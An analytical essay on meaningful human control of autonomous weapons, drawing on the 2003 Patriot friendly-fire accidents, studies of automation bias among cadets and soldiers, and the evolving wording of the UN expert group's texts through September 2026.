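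### Does the law already presuppose control?

Austria replied to the United States in May 2025 that the compromise term was not far from existing law. It cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and Rule 19 of customary humanitarian law, which both cover calling off attacks, and said they link control to predictability. The rules of proportionality and precautions also make little sense unless someone can foresee roughly what an attack will do. A commander cannot weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage without some idea of where the weapon will strike and who will be there.

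The law regulates how people prepare and conduct an attack as well as its effects. A commander who fires blindly into a village and happens to hit only soldiers has still broken the rule requiring precautions.

Estonia's own argument supports this reply. Its delegation said commanders and operators may rely on an autonomous weapon only if they are confident that, in the situation at hand, it will not lead to breaches of the law or other unintended consequences. That confidence requires understanding the weapon and limiting what it may encounter, which many supporters of meaningful human control would call control. The Dutch ministers reasoned similarly in 2022, when they named "human judgment" as the purpose of a ban and kept control as the means of achieving it.

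The disagreement still has practical consequences. If control is only a means, other means can replace it, so a state with better sensors could argue that its officers need to know less about the target area. If control is a duty in itself, a state that uses an uncontrolled weapon breaks the law, however good its sensors are and even if the weapon kills only enemy soldiers. Existing law favors the American view that control is only a means. It requires foresight and care, and sometimes the ability to cancel an attack, but no rule requires control for its own sake.

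However, states may still have good reason to create such a rule. Austria said that states had added to humanitarian law before, for example with the treaty on cluster munitions, and that doing so was their job. Mines Action Canada, a campaign group, added that the Convention's drafters had not imagined weapons with this much autonomy. Mexico preferred agreeing on specific new rules to imposing a common reading of the old ones. To answer these arguments, the United States has to show that a duty of control would be a bad rule, and its best evidence is the confusion over what control means.

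Article 36 tried to answer that objection too. It described the compromise term and "meaningful human control" as an "overarching shorthand" for the human role, which more specific duties would spell out. It said the draft text already did this by setting out what people must understand about the weapon and how they must control the context. The United States replied that a shorthand would only cause confusion.

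Both sides want specific measures, so they disagree less than it seems. A general requirement of control would matter most for a weapon that the drafters did not foresee. Suppose a treaty limited each munition's area and flight time, and an army then launched five hundred munitions that divided targets among themselves in ways no commander could follow. Under the general requirement, a court or another government could say that the commander lacked control even if every munition stayed within its limits. Without it, they would have to rely on the older rules about care and precautions.

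### Judgement long before the strike

Timing is another weakness of requiring judgement alone. Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 consultation that control should be "exercised at the time of attack, not long before", because the person using the weapon must decide whether civilian harm would be excessive in a situation that changes quickly. For the same reason, it argued, parameters are less useful the earlier they are set.

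Taken literally, this might exclude any weapon that searches for its target, but it need not do so if the attack begins at activation, as Boulanin and colleagues hold. On that view, an officer who sends a munition over an empty coast for half an hour is judging at the time of the attack, and little is likely to change before the attack ends. In case B, the officer's judgement may have been careful and correct at launch, but by the fourth hour it may no longer fit the situation in the town.

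Directive 3000.09 addresses this problem mainly through limits on time and area. These limits shorten the period that the officer must foresee, and a weapon that cannot keep to them must stop or request human input. But the directive sets no maximum and requires only that the limits be "consistent with commander and operator intentions". An officer who intends a five-hour search of a town can therefore comply by using a munition that reliably stops searching after five hours.

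## Does a person who can intervene really control the weapon?

The ability to intervene protects people only if the supervisor notices a mistake in time, understands it and stops the weapon. The duty under Article 57 to call off an unlawful attack depends on the same abilities. The best wartime evidence comes from the Patriot, an air defence system that the Dutch also use. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen, although the crews were trained and were watching their screens. Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets are more encouraging, but the participants had an easier task than the Patriot crews.

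### The Patriot accidents of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the operator can also abort the missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the accidents.

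The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into how a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both airmen. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without warning the airmen. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

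The crew had complied with the rules of engagement. American investigators agreed that they had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and found no negligence. But the British board thought the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. Instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and spent little time on false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The board believed that they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder if they had had that picture.

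Commanders then added a safeguard. They kept the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Hawley describes how this failed on 2 April. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

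U.S. Central Command gave a different account, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

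The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. According to Hawley, the officer removed a working safeguard without realising it. Central Command says several people checked the track, but if so, their agreement was weak confirmation because they all relied on the same kind of system. Nobody aborted the missiles in flight in either account. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to do so, which Hawley thought unfair because the crew probably never knew they had fired at an aircraft. Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

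American crews carried out eleven Patriot engagements in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, compared the nine missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights over the same thirty days. The crews mistakenly engaged roughly one in 20,000 of those flights, but these mistakes made up nearly one in five of their engagements. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, a substantial share of a system's alarms can be false even if it very rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile. A supervisor in that position should be suspicious of every alarm, but the crews had learned to trust them.

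The board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine Iraqi missiles did any damage. It thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but not the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

### Automation bias and vigilance

The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, call this an error of commission, one of the two usual forms of automation bias. The other is an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Someone supervising an autonomous weapon can make either error. They may believe the weapon when it labels a bus as a troop carrier, or they may not look for people standing beside a real troop carrier because the weapon did not flag them.

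Greater reliability can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, since checking seems like a waste of effort when the machine is nearly always right. People may therefore supervise a more reliable weapon less well, so engineers cannot treat reliability and human supervision as independent safeguards.

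Boredom adds to the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, people are very poor at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens. When something does happen, they notice it late and need time to understand it. They also lose skills they rarely use. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

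These failures had causes outside the control station. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that tests before the war had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the crews' training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, and its investigators criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. Hawley concluded that the operators had largely done what the Army had trained them to do.

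Hawley has since become more pessimistic. American air defences have long had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, officials consider the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the controls. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. After 2003 the Army added checks to firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when crews faced situations they had not trained for.

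Hawley is one expert, and his two reports describe the same accidents, so they should not count as independent evidence. But he had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, before the accidents, which makes his explanation more credible than one formed afterwards.

Supervisors can also trust a machine too little, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Hawley warns that operators who interfere too much during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. A duty to supervise does not specify whether the operator should guard against trusting the machine too much or too little.

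### What happens in experiments

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

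Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the probability of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI are most likely to rely on it too much.

The experiment is better evidence of who relies on AI than of who relies on it too much, because changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice pictures right on average, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively.

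Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. When the AI was wrong and the participant could have known it from the picture, they estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested the source of advice was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when it had undergone extensive testing as when it was still in training.

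This suggests that military education may help, but the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways, and the surveys were three years apart. The 8% may also be too low, because Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted rounds in which the participant already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. For the same reason, I would put little weight on their finding that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of rounds.

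The design also made resisting the AI easier than it was for the Patriot crew. Participants had to decide for themselves before they saw any advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the machine's classification first. The survey took a median of twelve minutes, so it could not measure how hours of watching affect people's attention.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (2026), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker et al. put 81 Australian officer cadets in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues. Each cadet watched twelve video clips and had to decide in each whether to shoot a stranger who produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. Some clips carried a correct AI label, some a wrong one and some none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the cadets decided correctly.

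The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need labels, so they blurred the clips for the last 27 cadets. The labels still made no significant difference. These cadets made 69% of their decisions correctly, compared with 78% for those who saw the clear clips, yet they felt more confident in their decisions. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the labels.

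The largest experiments with military participants suggest that military personnel trust AI targeting systems too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, quotes the main result, "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when an attack might cause a lot of collateral damage. When the system explained its recommendations, participants were less averse to them and weighed them more thoughtfully, though more trust is an improvement only if the recommendations are sound.

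Together, these experiments are good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests, but weaker evidence that a supervisor would stop a mistaken attack in war. The American and Australian cadets could look at the aircraft or the person for themselves, and nobody was attacking them. The Patriot crew, by contrast, saw a symbol on a screen and believed that a missile was about to hit them.

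### A time budget

A supervisor also needs enough time for each target. Suppose that checking a target takes 20 seconds and that a swarm of drones presents a new target every 5 seconds. In ten minutes, the swarm presents 120 targets and the supervisor checks 30. If the drones strike unless someone vetoes the attack, they can attack the other 90 before anyone has checked them. If they wait for approval, a backlog of 90 builds up, and the supervisor will be tempted to approve targets faster.

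With regular intervals, the share that the supervisor can check is the interval between targets divided by the checking time, up to 100%. Limits on the weapon change the result as follows, assuming that half the area contains half the targets:

| Limit | Time between targets | Targets presented | Targets checked | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ten minutes | 5 seconds | 120 | 30 | 25% |
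| Half the area | 10 seconds | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Target profile that excludes three-quarters of the objects | 20 seconds | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Two minutes instead of ten | 5 seconds | 24 | 6 | 25% |

A shorter operation reduces the number of unchecked targets from 90 to 18, but the share of targets checked does not increase because the pace stays the same.

Real targets would arrive less regularly. If they appear at random, every 20 seconds on average, and the drones do not wait while the supervisor is busy, the supervisor will miss half of them. The share checked is 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the checking time divided by the average interval between targets. To check 95% of the targets, the supervisor would need them to arrive more than six minutes apart on average.

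All of this assumes that at least 20 seconds pass between a drone presenting a target and striking it. If it strikes after 10 seconds, the supervisor cannot finish a single check, however few targets there are. A supervisor who finishes a check can still get the answer wrong, as the Patriot crew did with a whole minute for one aircraft.

Armed forces are already using AI to find targets faster. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) warns that decision aids increase the speed and scale at which forces can generate and attack targets. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people using the American Maven system matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. The smaller team has fewer people to notice mistakes. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes tests in which an AI produced more attack plans, and faster,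 but not all of them were workable, so people still had to check them. An official gave the example of matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target without accounting for cloud cover.

Press reports said that Israeli officers spent only seconds approving each target suggested by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. If accurate, this would be an extreme real example of brief human review. Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong, which makes them a poor basis for estimating how long people take to approve a target.

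### What a supervisor needs

Operators learn what the weapon is doing and give it commands through the human–machine interface, the subject of Ioana Puscas's 2022 study for UNIDIR. To be able to intervene, a supervisor needs information, time, training and a usable interface. Some of these were missing in the Patriot accidents.

To control a weapon, a person needs information other than the machine's own conclusion. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no connection to headquarters, so they had little they could use to challenge the symbol on the screen. A decision aid can create a similar problem by hiding alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software filters the possible targets and shows the commander only the "best" one. The commander can reject that target but cannot compare it with others.

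A good interface also makes clear what a command will do. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is right, the officer meant "ready" as an order to prepare, but it caused a system in automatic mode to fire. An inspector who tested the standby function would have found that it worked, because it prevented launches until someone released it. To find the problem, the test would have needed to include a hurried officer who had forgotten which mode the batteries were in.

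Training has to cover the rare cases in which the machine is wrong. Operators need to know how the weapon classifies objects and when it tends to fail, so more automation can require more training. Hawley doubts that simulators can fully meet this need, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are the hardest to train for. He also observes that the Army routinely reassigns Patriot operators before they become truly proficient. A treaty could require training, but it would be difficult to make an army keep operators in the same job for long enough.

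### When the link is lost

Even a well-trained supervisor cannot intervene without a link to the weapon. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that let a pilot lock on to a target on the screen. Onboard software then steers the drone to the target, even if jamming cuts the link. These drones are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense, because a person picked the target. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, however, write that drones that can track and attack enemies without human interaction have played a key role in Ukraine's strategy.

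How much a lost link matters depends on when it fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour that loses contact 500 metres from its target will arrive in 18 seconds. A supervisor who needs 20 seconds for a check could not have completed one even with a working link. If the drone loses contact five kilometres away, it will arrive in three minutes, and by then civilians may be beside a lorry that soldiers were using. If the drone can also choose a new target after losing contact, the supervisor no longer knows what it will attack.

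There are few reliable public figures on what such drones hit after losing contact, so we do not know how many mistakes a working link would have prevented. The fighting in Ukraine does show that armed forces are willing to give up the ability to intervene when the alternative is losing the drone.

### Do limits set beforehand work better?

The evidence counts against treating supervision as a sufficient safeguard. It counts equally against any version of meaningful human control that relies on an alert operator to catch the weapon's mistakes, because calling the task "control" does not give the operator more time or better information. The evidence is not a reason to remove the stop function, since even an unreliable supervisor may prevent some deaths. But adding a supervisor could make an attack more dangerous if commanders allow a wider search or a broader target profile because someone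 is watching.

The Patriot accidents also do not show that states should rely on limits set before activation, as the Dutch government did in 2016. The Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were a limit of this kind, and the British board found them much too broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, when the crew needed to recognise only those that Iraq might fire. Narrower criteria might well have saved the Tornado, but the people who set the criteria had failed to get them right despite having years to do so.

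The routes for returning aircraft were another limit set in advance. Planners had chosen them without considering where the Patriot batteries were, and the Defense Science Board later recommended safe corridors. Like narrower criteria, corridors would protect aircraft even when a Patriot crew was tired or misinformed, though not if a pilot had to leave the corridor, for example because the aircraft was damaged.

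After the F/A-18 accident, the U.S. Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that phase of the war, but they did not fire at all, and Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles for them to stop. Hawley thought that such missiles would often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the restriction might have led to deaths if Iraq had kept firing.

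None of the experiments compared supervision with tighter limits on targets, area or duration. The time budget shows that such limits can give a supervisor enough time to check each target, but not whether the limits would be well chosen. Researchers could test this by giving trained crews the same simulated attacks under different limits, with and without the ability to intervene, and counting the civilians hit.

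## What wording have the UN talks reached?

In September 2026 the expert group agreed that "control and human judgement" are needed for autonomous weapons to comply with the law of war. Earlier drafts had asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording applies "human" to judgement but not to control, and delegations spent much of the final week arguing about this change. Neither phrase mentions supervision or intervention. Elements of both remain in the measures listed below the phrase, but those measures have become weaker.

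| Version | Phrase | Notable features |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Context-appropriate human involvement and judgement | Covers weapons that need only nominal human input after activation |
| November 2024 | Context-appropriate human control and judgement | Bans the use of weapons that operate without it |
| May 2025 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Restricts targets to objects that are military by nature |
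| December 2025, debated in March 2026 | Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Lists five measures, but no longer bans weapons for lacking control |
| July 2026 | Human judgement and control | Lists four measures; drops the restriction to objects that are military by nature |
| September 2026 | Control and human judgement | Accepts direct or indirect control; drops ethics, predictability and design |

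### How the phrase took shape

From 2024 to 2026 the group had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a rolling text and kept revising it.

The rolling text of 26 July 2024 called for "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", according to Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024). "Involvement" is a weak requirement, since a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them is involved. But the text also classed a weapon as autonomous if it needed only nominal human input after activation, so a government could not have avoided the rules by adding such a button. Article 36 welcomed the sentence about nominal input as a guard against "bad-faith interpretations", but it was no longer in the text by December 2025.

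In November 2024 the text used "control" instead of "involvement". Digital Watch reports that the version of 8 November called human control and judgement essential to the use and effects of these weapons, and banned the use of weapons that operate without such control and judgement. The ban made control a condition of lawful use. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons*, which apparently discusses a draft from about this time, also describes a duty paired with a prohibition.

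A further revision, dated 12 May 2025 in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, put judgement before control. This order can be defended on practical grounds, because a commander first decides what the law requires and then makes the weapon conform to it. The revision also put the United States' preferred term first, but this did not win American support.

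Later in 2025 a group of states observed "growing convergence" around the phrase in *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025). But Varella reports that in May Austria and Belgium had said they would have preferred "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States had opposed the phrase altogether. Brazil liked "context-appropriate" because it reflects how the necessary control varies with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission. That flexibility probably won the phrase much of its support. But "context-appropriate" is no more specific than "meaningful" about how much control is enough, so the measures listed below the phrase had to specify that.

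### The chair's three questions

In den Bosch tried to clarify the phrase in May 2025 with a background paper and three questions, which he had first asked in March:

- Does humanitarian law always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets?
- Can people sometimes exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target?
- Which features of the context should determine how much control is necessary, and when?

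The United States objected to the phrase, but Human Rights Watch answered the questions and agreed that absolute human control is not required. It found the distinction between direct and indirect control hard to use because nobody had defined the terms. The background paper seemed to treat a kill switch as direct control and limits set in advance as indirect control. Human Rights Watch replied that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time the operator has to use it, and that limits become less effective the earlier they are set.

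This is a good answer because it replaces the distinction with something measurable. An operator with a kill switch and only two seconds to decide has direct control, but may protect civilians less well than an officer who limited the attack to an empty stretch of sea five minutes earlier.

On the third question, Human Rights Watch also thought the level of control should determine whether a context is suitable for the weapon, "not the other way around". States that wanted cluster munitions had often argued that they could safely use them against tanks in a desert, and then used them in cities and towns. Context can still matter, since a treaty could ban autonomous weapons in towns and allow them at sea. But the cluster munitions example suggests that such a limit has to be binding, because armies will not necessarily use a weapon only where its supporters promised.

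Australia, Brazil, France and Germany answered no to the first question. France still wanted operators to be able to monitor a weapon's reliability during deployment and, in some situations, to deactivate it where feasible. Austria said people need control during both development and engagement. In its view, "indirect" describes a different quality of control and does not mean control ends before the engagement. Mexico wanted people to be able to intervene when the situation on the ground changes or when the system shows a recognised bias.

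Ireland gave the fullest answer to the third question. It said the control needed depends on whether civilians are nearby, how hard the targets are to distinguish, what the technology can do and how predictably it behaves. A weapon on the open sea might therefore need less direct control than one in a town.

The ICRC says people should control a weapon's effects through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, and this position is probably the closest to the later drafts. A state can accept it without committing to have someone watch the weapon in flight.

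### The text debated in March 2026

The GGE on LAWS, as UN documents call the expert group, met from 2 to 6 March 2026 to debate a version dated 18 December 2025. It said that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. The phrase therefore governed the weapon's use and effects, and did not require a human decision on each target. States "should" ensure this judgement and control through five measures, among others:

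- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command and control, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
- Make its effects foreseeable and controllable, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.
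- Ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Under later parts of the text, states should train commanders and operators to understand what the weapon can and cannot do, give them understandable interfaces, and prevent automation bias "as much as possible". They should also ensure human judgement and control throughout the weapon's life cycle.

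The text did not mention supervision or require anyone to watch the weapon or the target area after activation. This is a serious gap, because the power to deactivate a weapon is of little use without information about either.

The fourth measure in the December text let states choose between a timer and the ability to deactivate a weapon after activation. Poland and Belgium had wanted people to have that ability. Under the timer option, the radar-hunting munition, which has no radio link, would comply if it destroyed itself after half an hour, even though nobody could stop it before then.

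Even the munition in case B, which searches a town for five hours, might satisfy the list, because the officer could define the town as the perimeter, limit the targets to military vehicles and set a timer. A separate rule in the draft would probably prohibit the attack. That rule bans using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The officer can hardly foresee who will be near the vehicle in the fourth hour. The draft would therefore protect the people in the town mainly through a rule about effects, which does not use the phrase.

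By January 2026, the text under discussion no longer included a ban on weapons without human control. It still contained a duty to ensure control, but did not make clear that a weapon without it was forbidden. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), delivered that month, asked for an explicit prohibition on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control or its context-appropriate equivalent, and said the substance mattered more than the term. It also asked to restore an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

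The chair had also moved the phrase "human judgement and control" from one part of the text to the next. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports his explanation that the earlier part dealt with existing humanitarian law and the later part with duties specific to autonomous weapons. The change may have been only editorial, but it is equally consistent with the American argument that control is not an existing legal requirement and with Austria's wish to create a new one.

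Observers at the January meeting also complained that the word "significantly" would let a weapon make smaller changes to its own mission, and that legal reviews, testing and training were only recommended.

Diplomats use square brackets to mark text still in dispute, and the only bracketed words were at the start of the definition. The passage on the human role had no brackets, but that did not mean states had accepted it. The chair wrote in the introduction that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. Three governments had also rejected the phrase the previous May.

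### A human chain of command

The December text used slightly different wording on accountability. It said states must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the 2019 guiding principles. This provision is stronger in one respect than the passage on judgement and control, because it uses "must" rather than "should".

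Stop Killer Robots (2026), the international campaign for a treaty, responded on 4 March that chains of command and control "will and must always be human". It was evidently worried that specifying "human" might imply that a chain of command could be non-human. It added that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful human control over the weapons. But it welcomed the measures on interfaces, guidance and training because they help users understand the weapon.

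The second point is more important. A chain of command describes how people relate to one another, and it can consist entirely of humans even when none of them can control the weapon. In case B, a captain may authorise the launch, a lieutenant may carry it out, and both may keep careful records. Investigators would know whom to question, but this would not help anyone stop the munition when a family gets into the vehicle. The expression supports accountability, which was one of the aims of meaningful human control, but it cannot replace control of the weapon.

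### Moving the word "human"

After the March session, the chair turned the rolling text into a draft final report. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists another rolling text dated 5 June and drafts of the report dated 7 July and 3 September. The July draft seems to drop "context-appropriate" from the phrase and deal with context separately.

The draft listed four measures, which Human Rights Watch describes as oversight by a responsible chain of command, limits on the operation, a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. It also restored the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

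But it no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) points out. That limit would have prevented autonomous weapons from targeting civilian vehicles that soldiers borrow.

In the last week of talks, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to an automatic, unofficial transcript of the debate, published in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel supported the change because the older phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling the system while it operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls needed to comply with the law. Other controls might include software that stops a munition from leaving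 a set area.

Pakistan replied that it is people who set the area, limit the duration and keep the ability to deactivate the weapon. It argued that if the text put "human" before "judgement" but not before "control", a reader might conclude that a machine could control itself. Norway was also sceptical. It wanted to preserve a central role for people in the use of force, human interpretation of the law, and people's ability to apply the resulting judgements to the weapon.

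Software can enforce a limit, as Britain says, but somebody has to choose that limit, as Pakistan says. The wording matters if a government later claims that a weapon's own safeguards amount to control. The chair tried to prevent that claim by adding a sentence saying that humans exercise control "directly or indirectly". Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because of that sentence.

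The sentence said that people exercise control in this way "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that the use will comply with the law. Pakistan warned that such a determination might become a substitute for control. Israel, by contrast, disliked the words because they might require a human determination every time someone used the weapon. Ireland's proposal that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement would have met Pakistan's concern.

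States also disagreed about the list of measures. Bangladesh feared that phrases such as "can limit" and "inter alia" would make essential safeguards optional. Canada preferred the older phrase but thought the measures should depend on the context and were not cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's introduction to the list because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That ambiguity may have helped the negotiations, but an engineer or a judge would still have to decide whether the measures were required.

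The chair's revision had also removed the limit on the number of engagements, because the "scale" of an operation was thought to cover it already. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked him to restore it. Norway said that making people authorise the weapon again after a certain number of attacks keeps its results in line with what they intended. This would be a modest form of intervention, in which a munition carrier might attack two radars and then have to wait for an officer's authorisation before attacking a third.

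### Which weapons the phrase covers

The duty of control applies only to weapons that the text defines as autonomous. In May 2025 the definition covered weapons that select and engage a target without human intervention. The December version added "identify". Austria had warned in May that adding this word would mean only one of the five loitering munitions in the chair's background paper counted as an autonomous weapon. To limit this effect, the December version also specified that a weapon does not fall outside the definition merely because a person set the parameters of its targets.

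In September the group excluded weapons when the people planning or carrying out an attack have chosen a specific target or a specific group of targets. During the debate, Norway gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road, according to a UN transcript. On the last day, according to the United Nations, the chair put on record the group's understanding that a specific group includes a formation that people have identified, but not a category of targets within which the system makes its own choice. Directive 3000.09 makes a very similar distinction between a particular formation of tanks and a model of tank.

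The text therefore does not cover a munition that an officer sends after the convoy, even if the munition has no radio link and selects which of the tanks to hit, but it does cover one that searches a valley for any tank. This distinction is reasonable while the convoy is alone on the road. It is less reasonable if the convoy drives into a village, because none of the text's measures would apply to the munition there, although the officer would still have to obey the ordinary rules on attacks.

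### What the final report left out

On 3 September, with a day and a half of the talks left, the chair presented a revised draft. According to a United Nations transcript, he had deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He kept the requirement of predictability and related requirements, with added explanation, because many delegations considered predictability very important.

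It did not last. The group officially adopted its report on Friday 4 September, although the chair had proposed stopping the clock and delegates actually finished in the early hours of Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was missing from the final version:

- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
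- ethical considerations
- design and development
- international law other than humanitarian law

Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The chair describes the last item on the list a little differently, as compliance with international law "applicable in armed conflict". Norway had read similar American wording as including human rights law wherever it applies in war. If that reading is right, the report is somewhat broader than Human Rights Watch suggests.

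Removing the reference to predictability weakens control the most, because commanders must foresee a weapon's effects to limit them. The rule about anticipating and limiting effects, if it survived unchanged, covers part of what was lost, but it applies to a particular attack and gives manufacturers less guidance. Removing the reference to design and development is also odd, because Israel and others had argued that design is one of the stages at which people exercise judgement.

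The limits on a weapon's power to change its mission, one of the measures of control, apparently also disappeared. Türkiye was still explaining how it understood them on the last afternoon. A week later, France listed them among the elements missing from the report, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. Panama regretted more generally the loss of guidance on how to apply judgement and control in practice. Neither France nor Human Rights Watch listed the ability to deactivate a weapon among the losses, so some form of it probably remains.

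The chair, Italy and the United States summarised the report at that meeting. They mentioned control, human judgement and measures to put them into practice, and Italy added that people may exercise control and judgement directly or indirectly. None mentioned the Irish proposal. The United States, which had rejected the compromise phrase sixteen months earlier, praised the paragraphs on control and human judgement as "critical advances in our collective thinking".

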